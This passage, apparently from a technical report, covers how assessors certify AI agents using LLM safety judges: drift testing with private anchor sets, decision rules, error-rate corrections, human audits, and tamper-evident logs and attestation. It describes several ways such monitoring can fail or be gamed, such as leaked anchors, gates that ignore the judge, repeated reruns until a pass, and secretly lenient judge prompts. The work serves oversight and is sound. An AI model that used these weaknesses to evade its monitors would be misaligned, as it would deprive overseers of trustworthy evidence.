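$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2\,]}{(0.9 - 0.8)^2} \approx 196$$

trajectories, or about 200. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square bracket adds up the variances of the two sets of verdicts.

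Using the same trajectories on both dates removes the variation that comes from some violations being easier to spot than others. Only the trajectories whose verdict changed now matter. Let $d$ be their share and $\delta$ the net fall in sensitivity, here 0.10. The standard test for such pairs, McNemar's test, needs about

$$n = \frac{\bigl(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\,\bigr)^2}{\delta^2}$$

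unsafe trajectories.

| Caught before, missed now | Missed before, caught now | Unsafe trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | about 80 |
| 12.5% | 2.5% | about 115 |
| 15% | 5% | about 155 |
| 18% | 8% | about 200 |

In the last row, the two sets of verdicts are unrelated, so pairing does not reduce the number of trajectories needed per test. Even then, the assessor can reuse the same 200 trajectories, whereas the unpaired design requires 400 in total. The second row shows how much a flip rate of about 5% would add to the number in the first row.

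Some verdicts will differ between runs of an unchanged judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that when a judge compared two closely matched chatbots, 21.2% of its outcomes on single prompts changed on an identical rerun. An assessor who finds ten newly missed violations needs to know how many to expect from an unchanged judge. Running the anchor set twice on the day of certification provides that baseline.

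Checking for an increase in false alarms requires a separate set of safe trajectories. With the example certificate's limit of 20 flags, a fall in specificity from 0.99 to 0.97 could change the certification result. Detecting that fall takes about 400 safe trajectories, even if every changed verdict goes in the same direction. The assessor can use the 1,000 stored trajectories for this. McNemar's test ignores unchanged verdicts, so a person needs to read only the trajectories whose verdicts changed.

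Unsafe trajectories are harder to collect because a good agent produces few. The assessor can add known incidents or construct violations, but constructed cases may be misleading. In Zhang and Yang's study, one new judge was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a set that included constructed cases but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary proposals, a difference that could have been due to chance. The anchor set should therefore include borderline cases from real runs.

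A nonsignificant result should come with a confidence interval. Suppose, out of 200 unsafe anchors, the judge misses six that it used to catch and catches four that it used to miss. Its estimated sensitivity has fallen by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 2 points to a fall of about 4. The assessor can then say a fall of 10 points is very unlikely, which is more useful than "no change detected".

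Repeating the test raises the risk of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Li found that the common practice of repeating the test after every new observation gave false alarms in 67% to 75% of simulated streams in which nothing changed. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests. With twelve tests, the unpaired design then needs about 340 trajectories each time instead of 200.

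Li uses a method that lets the assessor check for a change at any time. It starts with a score of 1 and, after each anchor, multiplies the score by a factor that averages 1 if the judge has not changed. A steady shift in one direction makes the score grow. For an unchanged judge, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the assessor checks. Li's version, which tracks several scores at once and uses a higher threshold, gave false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams.

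At the prices used earlier, one pass over an anchor set of 200 trajectories of 10,000 words each costs about $13. An assessor can afford to run the set every month, and again whenever a cheaper test indicates a change.

### Secrecy and renewal

The anchor set becomes less useful if others learn its contents. A developer who knew which violations the judge misses could leave those faults in the agent. A judge model trained on the trajectories and their labels could score well on them without being better at finding new violations. The assessor should therefore keep the set private and publish only its size, its mix of cases and the results.

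The provider of a hosted judge receives every anchor at every retest, so the anchors stay entirely private only if the judge is self-hosted. With a hosted judge, the assessor can ask for terms that forbid the provider from storing the data or training on it, and can mix the anchors with ordinary trajectories to make them harder to recognise.

Anchors also go out of date. Li warns that if the standard behind the labels changes, a disagreement between judge and labels no longer shows that the judge has changed, and recommends relabelling from time to time. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one, to cover new kinds of failure as well.

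An assessor can combine the two by replacing part of the set at a time. If 50 of 200 unsafe trajectories are new, the assessor can still compare the other 150 with their verdicts from the day of certification, even if the original judge is no longer available. The 50 new ones have no earlier verdicts, so the assessor should run them through the original judge while it is still available. If a judge that has already become more lenient evaluates them first, its verdicts become their baseline.

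## From unreliable verdicts to a pass or fail decision

An assessor uses a *decision rule* to turn a judge's verdicts into a pass or fail result. ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, defines a decision rule in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) as a rule that describes how a laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it states that something meets a requirement. The rule in the example certificate passes the agent if the judge flags at most 20 of 1,000 trajectories as unsafe. ILAC calls a rule like this, which makes no allowance for uncertainty, *simple acceptance*.

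### Average rates and zero tolerance

Random flips partly cancel in a count of unsafe verdicts. Suppose the judge flags 18 of 1,000 stored trajectories on average and has a flip rate of 1%. Each trajectory adds half the flip rate to the variance of the count, so the variance is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. A rerun exceeds a limit of 20 flags about 13% of the time. With 10,000 trajectories, an average of 180 flags and a limit of 200, a rerun exceeds the limit only about 0.2% of the time.

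The choice of tasks affects the count more than the judge's flips do. Across fresh sets of 1,000 tasks, the count would have a standard deviation of about 4.2, and averaging over any number of judge reruns would lower it only to 3.6. Ayyagari found something similar in rankings of chatbots. With Gemini as the judge, four to six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because the benchmarks contain a limited number of prompts, a problem that a perfectly repeatable judge would not fix.

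Passing with a limit of 20 is therefore weak evidence that the agent behaves unsafely at most 2% of the time. Even with an error-free judge, an agent that behaves unsafely in exactly 2% of runs passes about 56% of the time, and one at 2.5% passes about 18% of the time. To keep the 2% agent's chance of passing below 5%, the assessor has to lower the limit to 12. ILAC calls the gap between the two limits, here 8, a *guard band*. The lower limit also makes good agents fail more often. An agent that behaves unsafely in 1% of runs now fails about 21% of the time.

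Some assessors may prefer a stricter rule, under which a single "unsafe" verdict fails the agent. Random flips do not cancel under this rule. Suppose all 1,000 trajectories are safe and the judge wrongly flags each with a probability of 0.1%. The agent passes with probability

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37,$$

and two independent assessments disagree 2 × 0.368 × 0.632, or about 46.5%, of the time. If an update to the judge raises the false alarm rate to 0.3%, the chance of passing falls to 5%, although the agent has not changed.

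This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. If the judge instead always wrongly flags the same trajectory, the false alarm rate is still 0.1%, but the agent fails every time.

A human reviewer can fix much of this by checking every flag. The agent then passes if the reviewer confirms no violations, and the reviewer reads only one false alarm on average, or three after the update. But the reviewer never sees the violations the judge misses. If one trajectory is unsafe and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80, the agent still passes 20% of the time.

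### Correcting the flagged rate

When the assessor knows how often the judge errs, a formula can correct the flagged rate. Let $\theta$ be the true share of unsafe trajectories, $Se$ the judge's sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The judge correctly flags a share $\theta\,Se$ of all trajectories and wrongly flags a share $(1-\theta)(1-Sp)$, so the flagged rate $p$ is

$$p = \theta\,Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp).$$

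Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. If the judge flags 2% of trajectories and has a sensitivity of 0.80, the result depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected rate of unsafe trajectories |
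|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 1.3% |
| 0.98 | 0% |
| 0.97 | −1.3% |

At a specificity of 0.98, a perfectly safe agent would receive 20 flags in 1,000 trajectories, so the observed 2% is compatible with no violations. With these error rates, the raw count overstates the number of violations when the true rate is below about 9% and understates it when the true rate is higher.

A negative result means the judge raised fewer flags than its assumed false alarm rate predicts. This can happen by chance or because the specificity estimate is poor. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. One of its specificity estimates was based on only three labelled items, and three of the four rates corrected with that estimate fell below zero.

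The assessor therefore needs a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty of the error rates. Lee and colleagues start from the variance

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of judged trajectories and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled safe and unsafe ones. When violations are rare, $\theta^2$ is tiny and the safe cases matter most. With 1,000 judged trajectories, a specificity of 0.98 and 200 labelled safe cases, the 95% interval around the corrected rate of zero reaches up to about 2.7%. With 2,000 labelled safe cases it reaches 1.4%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten cases of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

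### Error rates that do not transfer

Sensitivity and specificity measured on one agent's trajectories may be wrong for another's. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting bias. If the true values for the new agent are $Se^*$ and $Sp^*$, the corrected rate is off by

$$\frac{\theta\,(Se^* - Se) + (1-\theta)(Sp - Sp^*)}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

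Suppose the assessor measured a specificity of 0.98, but the new agent writes longer records, on which the judge's specificity is only 0.97. The corrected rate is then about 1.3 percentage points too high, more than half of the certificate's 2% limit.

Real differences can be much larger. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the trajectories, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Longer trajectories may also involve harder tasks, so length may not be the cause.

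The denominator, known as Youden's J, is small when the judge is weak, so dividing by it enlarges any such mismatch. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's J was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Using one correction for both models on these questions could produce a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a shared correction. A certifier who compares agents would have to do the same for each agent.

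### A passing limit for an imperfect judge

The decision rule can incorporate the judge's errors directly. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from a limit $\alpha$ on the true failure rate and convert it to the flagged rate that an agent exactly at the limit would produce:

$$\alpha' = (1-Sp) + (Se+Sp-1)\,\alpha.$$

If the limit is 2% unsafe trajectories, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 will flag, on average, 3.56% of the trajectories from an agent exactly at the limit. The pass threshold is this rate minus a margin for sampling error in both the judged trajectories and the labelled cases used to measure the judge. The table applies the paper's formula to 1,000 judged trajectories, with 200 labelled unsafe cases and a 5% risk of passing an agent at the limit.

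| Labelled safe cases | Most flags allowed | Chance that a perfectly safe agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | about 22% |
| 2,000 | 24 | about 84% |

The second limit is higher than the original 20 because the assessor now has good evidence that about 20 flags will be false. With only 200 safe cases, the judge's specificity is so uncertain that most perfectly safe agents fail.

Feng and colleagues also work out when their test, which uses a judge, is better than one that uses only a small random sample labelled by people. By their criterion, using the judge in this example is worse than ignoring it for an agent with a true violation rate of 1%. The judge's false alarms are twice as common as real violations, and a small random sample contains too few violations to measure its sensitivity. A separate set of labelled violations, such as an anchor set, can help measure sensitivity if the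 judge detects them about as often as it detects the agent's own violations.

Their main illustration uses a failure limit of 25%, far above what a safety certificate would normally allow, and they warn that their approximations may become inaccurate when failures are rare. They also advise using separate data to choose the judge. If the assessor tries ten judges on the labelled cases and keeps the best, that judge's measured error rates will probably be too low.

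### When the judge flags nothing

A result of zero flags still leaves room for violations. Assume that the judge raises no false alarms. It then flags each trajectory with probability $\theta\,Se$, and the chance of no flags in $n$ independent trajectories is $(1-\theta\,Se)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest violation rate that the assessor cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

$$\theta_{\max} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n \times Se} \approx \frac{3}{n \times Se}.$$

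For 1,000 trajectories, the bound is 0.30% with a perfect judge and 0.37% with a sensitivity of 0.80. If an update lowers the sensitivity to 0.40, the bound doubles to 0.75%, but the report still shows zero flags. Assuming no false alarms is harmless here, because false alarms would only make a clean result less likely.

A certifier cannot detect such a fall in sensitivity from the verdicts alone. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) points out that, in automated fraud checks, a shift in unlabelled scores does not show how the error rates have changed, so the operator has to set in advance how much change to allow for. A certifier could assume, for example, that sensitivity may fall from 0.80 to 0.70 before the next anchor test, and report a bound of 0.43%.

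The sensitivity is also an estimate. A simple way to account for its uncertainty is to split the 5% risk of error in half. The assessor uses a lower limit for sensitivity that is too high at most 2.5% of the time, and replaces the 3 in the formula with $-\ln 0.025 \approx 3.7$.

| Labelled violations that the judge caught | Lower limit for sensitivity | Bound after 0 flags in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
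| Sensitivity known to be 80% | 80% | 0.37% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% | 0.50% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% | 0.56% |
| 8 of 10 | 44% | 0.83% |

The bound is useless if the monitor cannot detect the relevant failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations. With perfect sensitivity, this would suggest a failure rate below 3%, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. Since the gate caught none of the 23, the lower limit for its sensitivity is zero, and the formula gives no bound.

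The judge model had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all of them. The developers had made the gate depend only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, so the judge's scores could not affect it. An assessor should therefore measure the sensitivity of the whole system that produces the pass or fail decision, including the software that acts on the judge's reply.

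### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

If people label a small random sample of the agent's own trajectories, the assessor doesn't have to rely on judge error rates measured elsewhere. In *prediction-powered inference*, the assessor takes the share of the large set that the judge flags and subtracts the difference between the judge's rate and the human rate in the sample. Suppose the judge flags 2% of 10,000 trajectories. In a random sample of 500 others from the same agent, the judge flags 10 and people find 6 unsafe. The judge's rate was 0.8 percentage points too high in the sample, so the estimated unsafe rate is 2.0% − 0.8% = 1.2%.

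This method is unbiased even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge adds noise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the resulting variance. For example, with a true rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.99 and a very large number of judge verdicts, the basic method needs about 20% more human labels than an estimate that ignores the judge. A tuned version, which gives the judge's verdicts less weight, needs about 35% fewer than that estimate. If the specificity is 0.999 instead, both versions need about 70% fewer.

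Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, but Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it remains unbiased when the labelled cases contain a different share of violations from the test set. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice if humans can label a random sample of the trajectories under review. Rogan–Gladen is more suitable if the only labels come from an older collection, but it fails if the judge's error rates have changed since then.

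The sample can give some trajectories a higher chance of selection than others. An assessor can have people read all flagged trajectories and a random share of the rest, then weight each violation they find by the inverse of its trajectory's chance of selection. Suppose people confirm 10 of the 18 flags in the running example. They also read 200 of the 982 unflagged trajectories and find one violation. That violation counts as 982/200, or about 4.9, so the estimate is 14.9 violations in 1,000.

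Ameur and colleagues use a more general version of this design. On a simulated benchmark with four agents, a single reused correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points, while estimates based on random human audits had a bias below 0.3 points.

Reading only the flagged trajectories is not enough. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves, for search systems that select items for review, that labels on the selected items cannot bound what the system missed, however many unlabelled items are available. The assessor therefore has to sample the unflagged trajectories too. If people read 200 of these and found no violations, 13 missed violations would still be plausible at the 95% level, which together with the 10 confirmed ones would exceed the limit of 20. To rule out more than 10 missed violations, people would have to read about 235 unflagged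 trajectories and find no violations, which would take about 157 hours at the reading speed assumed earlier.

### Correlated tasks and selective automation

An assessor might also let the judge decide only the cases it handles reliably and send the rest to people. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang et al., 2026) examines how many cases a judge can decide while its error rate on them stays within a set limit. The judge scores each trajectory on whether the agent completed its task, and the system automatically rejects trajectories that score below a threshold. Labelled data determine how high that threshold can be.

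The usual certificate for such a threshold assumes independent trajectories, but evaluators run many attempts at the same task, and these tend to succeed or fail together. The formula for effective votes therefore also applies to attempts at one task. In one set of simple web tasks, attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.80, so the 512 trajectories carried about as much information as 39 independent ones.

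On that set, the usual certificate allowed the judge to decide 98% of cases with an error budget of 20%. When Gan and colleagues repeatedly drew new sets of tasks from the data, the error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of draws, although the certificate was supposed to limit this to 5%.

Their repair builds the resampling into the certificate:

1. Choose 40 candidate thresholds in advance.
2. For each threshold, draw whole tasks at random with replacement, keep all attempts at each drawn task, and calculate the error rate. Repeat this many times.
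3. Accept the threshold only if at least 99.875% of the calculated error rates are within the budget. The strict figure allows for testing 40 thresholds.
4. Of the accepted thresholds, use the one that lets the judge decide the most cases.

In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, the repaired certificate violated its guarantee in at most 1% of trials and allowed almost as many cases to be automated as the usual one. The usual certificate's guarantee also held in the simulations, so the evidence against it comes from resampling one real dataset. Simpler corrections for correlation were valid but mostly too conservative to certify anything.

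With an error budget of 10%, a small judge that the researchers trained could take over the evaluation of 30% of trajectories on tool-use tasks and 59% on live web tasks. If reading a trajectory takes six minutes, this saves about 30 hours per thousand trajectories on tool-use tasks and 59 hours on web tasks. GPT-5.6-sol could take over 70% of the evaluation on web tasks but none on tool-use tasks.

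These results concern task success and do not carry over easily to safety. The savings came from automatically rejecting failed runs, and the certificate rarely allowed the judge to accept successful ones. A safety assessor, however, would mostly want to accept trajectories as safe without reading them. A 10% error budget would also be meaningless for safety, because if only 2% of trajectories are unsafe, the assessor could accept all of them unread and stay within it. A useful budget would have to be far below the rate of unsafe trajectories, and certifying it would take many more labelled tasks.

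Correlation also weakens the example certificate. If its 1,000 trajectories came from 100 tasks with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.25, they would be equivalent to about 308 independent ones. Even with a perfect judge, the bound after zero flags would rise from 0.3% to roughly 1%.

### Rare violations

As agents become safer, an audit of a given size reveals less about them. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) proves this for *calibration error*, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's error rate and $m$ the number of labelled cases. When $m\varepsilon$ is well below 1, no method can reliably detect a calibration error as large as $\varepsilon$, because in most audits of that size the model makes no errors. The number of labelled cases needed grows at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

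Wang's theorems are about confidence scores, but the same arithmetic limits a search for unsafe behaviour. If violations occur at a rate of $\varepsilon$, the probability that an audit of $m$ trajectories contains none is about $e^{-m\varepsilon}$, which is 37% when $m\varepsilon = 1$. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80, an assessor who wants a 95% chance of at least one correct flag needs about 375 trajectories at a violation rate of 1%, 3,750 at 0.1%, and 37,500 at 0.01%.

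Wang also proves that more unlabelled evaluation cannot replace labels. Two models could give the same answers with the same confidence, yet one could be well calibrated and the other badly calibrated because more of its answers are wrong. A method that never consults the correct answers must return the same estimate for both, so it is wrong about at least one. This applies to an LLM judge of any ability, but it is a worst-case result that assumes nothing about how the judge's output relates to the truth. A judge does provide information if its error rates are known, but measuring those rates requires labelled cases.

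Wang shows that an auditor can estimate calibration error more accurately by choosing which cases to label than by taking them as they come. Similarly, an assessor testing an agent can concentrate on risky tasks. Suppose that violations occur only in tasks that involve deleting files, that these make up 1% of ordinary use, and that the agent misbehaves in 1% of them. The overall violation rate is then 0.01%, but the assessor needs only 375 deletion tasks instead of 37,500 random ones. However, the assessor has to know which tasks are risky, and the result doesn't cover violations in other tasks.

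### Limits and reruns fixed in advance

A single limit forces a pass or fail even when the evidence supports neither. ILAC also describes rules with four outcomes: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. Merging the two middle ones gives an "undecided" band. For 1,000 independent trajectories, an error-free judge and a 5% risk of a wrong decision on either side of the 2% limit, the rule would be:

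| Unsafe trajectories | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | Pass |
| 13 to 28 | Undecided |
| 29 or more | Fail |

The example's 18 flags fall in the undecided band. With an imperfect judge, the assessor has to move both limits, as Feng and colleagues do for the passing limit. ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before the measurements, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one.

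The plan also has to specify what the assessor does after an undecided result. Adding tasks or human review is usually more useful than rerunning the judge. If the assessor adds tasks, the plan should specify how many and when to check the result. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits in which the assessor recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every trajectory, up to 3,000. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for continuous checking, using a method related to the one Li uses to monitor judges, did so in 99.5% but were wider.

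The plan should also specify the number of judge reruns and how to combine their verdicts. One reasonable choice is three reruns per trajectory, with human review of any trajectory that receives at least one "unsafe" verdict or an unusable reply. An assessor who decides on reruns only after seeing a failure can keep rerunning the judge until the agent passes. Suppose an agent's stored trajectories receive 24 "unsafe" verdicts on average, with a flip rate of 1%. Under the original limit of 20, the agent has about a 6% chance of passing a single run and about a 45% chance of passing at least one of ten. Under the zero-tolerance rule, five attempts raise the safe agent's chance of passing from 37% to 90%. The safe agent deserves to pass, but allowing repeated attempts also makes it much easier for unsafe agents to pass.

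Drug manufacturers call this practice "testing into compliance". BioPharm International describes companies that tested a batch repeatedly until one sample met the specification, then accepted the batch on that result. The issue became prominent after a 1993 lawsuit between the US government and Barr Laboratories. Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance partly to stop companies from retesting this way without a proper investigation.

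The current version, FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), allows a laboratory to invalidate a failing result if there is clear evidence of laboratory error. Without such evidence, the manufacturer must conduct a full investigation under a predefined procedure and may not just assume the test was wrong.

An assessor can adopt the same rule for judges. The assessor may then discard a run for a documented fault, such as a truncated transcript or a call to the wrong snapshot, but not for an unwelcome count. Changing the prompt or the judge model after a failure also counts as another attempt. The assessor has to check passing runs for the same faults, because someone who looks for faults only after failures would discard more failures than passes.

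## Records, replay and proof of which model ran

When an assessor discards a run because of a documented fault, other people need to be able to check both that the fault was real and the verdicts the assessor kept. This requires a record of what the judge received and returned, and sometimes evidence that the named model wrote the reply.

### Three kinds of replay

People use the word "replay" for three different checks.

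| Check | What it needs | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record again | The stored input, raw reply and parser | The stored reply leads to the stored verdict |
| Rerunning the judge | Access to the same snapshot, and enough runs to compare proportions | The judge still gives this verdict about as often |
| Recomputing the run exactly | The weights, seed, software and hardware arrangement, with batch-invariant kernels | The recorded model and settings produce exactly this reply |

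A checker can still read a judge's recorded replies after the provider has withdrawn the model. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a program that records agent runs and can replay them by feeding the stored model replies back to the agent's software. Replay made no live model calls in ten test scenarios, but only 2 of 10 tool-using workloads ran to the end, because the program did not supply the stored tool results. This problem doesn't arise for a judge that uses no tools, since the checker only has to run the parser on the stored reply.

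Rerunning the judge is most informative when the record contains many runs. If the judge originally returned "unsafe" in 21 of 50 runs, a result of 24 in 50 today is consistent with the record, but 40 in 50 is not. A single stored verdict is much harder to check this way. If the record contains one "safe" verdict and the judge now returns "unsafe" in 45 of 50 runs, the original may have been a rare result, the judge may have changed, or someone may have edited the record.

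Recomputing a reply exactly rules out editing, but it does not show how the assessor chose the run. Suppose a judge flags a trajectory 90% of the time. An assessor who tries 20 seeds has an 88% chance of getting at least one "safe" reply, and anyone could then recompute that reply exactly. The assessor should therefore fix a rule for generating the seeds before the first run.

### What to store with a verdict

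The table shows an invented record for one verdict from a self-hosted judge.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Trajectory 412, judge run 2 of 3 planned |
| Text the judge received | Complete prompt, 13,204 tokens, with its hash |
| Completeness | All 86 messages and 41 tool calls from the original record are present |
| Policy | Version 3.1, full text and hash |
| Judge | Qwen3-32B, with a hash of the weight files |
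| Settings | Temperature 1, seed 9021, limit of 2,000 tokens, BF16, one H100, exact version of the serving software |
| Raw reply | Full text, 412 tokens, ending in "VERDICT: UNSAFE" |
| Parser | Version 1.4, which reads the last line and sends unreadable replies to a person |
| Verdict | Unsafe |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:07 UTC |
| Discarded runs | One, at 13:52. The conversion software stopped after message 60. The reply ("safe") and the name of the person who discarded it are on file |

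The assessor has to store the texts as well as their hashes, because nobody can recover a trajectory from its hash. If a trajectory contains passwords or personal data, the assessor can share a redacted copy, but a judge given that copy may reply differently, so exact recomputation requires the original.

With a hosted judge, the assessor can't hash the weights, so they have to store the snapshot name and any identifiers the provider returned instead. The list of discarded runs is the hardest item to check, because an assessor can leave a run out. A published plan with numbered runs makes gaps visible. For a hosted judge, the provider's request count is a further check.

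### Repeatable decisions with low accuracy

Financial firms have reason to want replay, because a regulator may ask them to reproduce an old decision. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) built a test harness for this and ran seven models more than 4,700 times at temperature zero. The agents had three tasks of 50 cases each. In one task, they escalated, dismissed or investigated alerts about suspicious transactions, which resembles a safety judge's job.

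The harness counts a case as repeatable only if every run ends in the same decision. The paper reports that small models repeated themselves almost perfectly while getting 20% to 42% of cases right. These figures come from one model, Qwen2.5 7B.

| Task | Cases Qwen2.5 7B decided the same way every time | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the most common correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction alerts | 100% | 38% | 50% |
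| Proposed trades | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Data errors | 94% | 42% | 60% |

Qwen chose "investigate" for 76% of the alerts, although that was right for only 20% of them. The last column follows from the answer key. A program that dismissed every alert would have been perfectly repeatable and more accurate than Qwen. Another small model, gpt-oss 20B, was much less repeatable, at 62% to 86%, so small models are not always consistent.

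Across 21 combinations of model and task, the correlation between repeatability and accuracy was −0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.31. The interval is too wide to exclude a moderate relationship in either direction. The paper's first version, from January 2026, reported a correlation of 0.45 between repeatability and *faithfulness*, the share of an agent's claims that match the evidence it retrieved. That figure came from reconstructed data. The March version used measured runs instead, but it compared repeatability with accuracy and did not measure faithfulness in those runs.

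An agent's decision is also easier to reproduce than the steps that led to it. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the same decision every time on 72% of the alerts but made the same tool calls every time on only 44%, so it would satisfy a regulator more often if the regulator required only the same decision.

Repeated runs can measure an inconsistent agent's average accuracy, so Khatchadourian goes too far in arguing that firms should establish repeatability first because nobody can validate such an agent's accuracy. The argument is better for individual decisions. If each decision has a 95% chance of coming out the same, an examiner who replays 20 of them has only a 36% chance of seeing them all match. A safety judge's stored reply shows what it originally decided, but measuring how often such decisions are right still requires labelled trajectories.

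### Signed and witnessed logs

A checker who was not present needs to know that nobody rewrote the records later. The assessor can make changes detectable by hashing each record, then repeatedly hashing the hashes in pairs until one remains, called the *root*. Changing a single character in any record changes the root. The assessor can prove that one of 1,000 records belongs under a given root by supplying only about ten other hashes.

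The assessor signs the records and sends each new root to an outside witness, who keeps it with the date. If the assessor later changes a verdict, the records no longer match the root the witness kept, and the assessor has to explain why. NovaFabric combines such a log with signatures and timestamps from an independent service, and its checks rejected all three kinds of tampering in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests.

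Logging adds little overhead. In a large test, NovaFabric accepted about 62 requests a second, far more than an audit of 1,000 trajectories needs. Web security already uses logs of this type at internet scale, but NovaFabric is experimental, and no independent party has yet tried its verification procedure.

The log does not show that the records were true when the assessor signed them. As Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges, someone who holds the signing key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it. A dishonest assessor could write a verdict by hand, attribute it to a well-known judge and log it properly.

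### Attested execution

Special hardware can provide evidence of how a verdict was produced. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or change. The chip measures the software loaded into this environment and signs a statement of the result with a key that nobody can extract. The signed statement is called an *attestation*.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this for safety tests when the model's owner and the auditor do not trust each other:

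1. The auditor and the model's owner check that the environment is running the agreed software.
2. The owner uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and data.
3. The environment runs the test and publishes an attestation that ties the hashes of the model and test to the result.
4. When the model later serves users, the hardware checks its hash and signs a link between each reply, the model and the audit result.

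The last step lets outsiders establish a chain of custody, which they cannot currently do at commercial providers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies the same idea to monitors. The attestation covers a monitor model, the model's verdict and the output it judged, so nobody can attach the verdict to a different output.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It handled 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the measured prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens give a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of ordinary processors without the protection. At the prototype's average speed, one machine would take about 82 days to process the 13 million tokens in the example audit.

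GPUs with built-in protection should be much faster, and Schnabl and colleagues expect them to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold. Another approach runs the heavy computation on an unprotected GPU and has the protected processor check the results. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that checking a model's attention calculations this way was 11 to 20 times faster than repeating them inside the protected processor.

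Everyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections before. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak the model or the test questions.

### Recomputation with a tolerance

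A checker who has the model's weights can recompute a run without special hardware. If the checker's servers differ from the assessor's, rounding will make some numbers differ, so the check has to distinguish rounding differences from a real change.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores a compact fingerprint of the model's activations. For every 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest values in the final layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. A 500-token reply needs about 4 kilobytes. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished reply through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating the reply, and compares the values with the stored ones.

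The check allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 such differences. Adding an instruction to the prompt caused at least 67, even when the instruction was only to praise tacos. The method could therefore expose an assessor who secretly told a judge to be lenient, although very small changes to a prompt or model are harder to detect, according to the paper.

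A fingerprint shows that the judge model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. An assessor could type a favourable verdict, run the judge over it and store a valid fingerprint. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) detects this by also checking whether the judge would have chosen those tokens.

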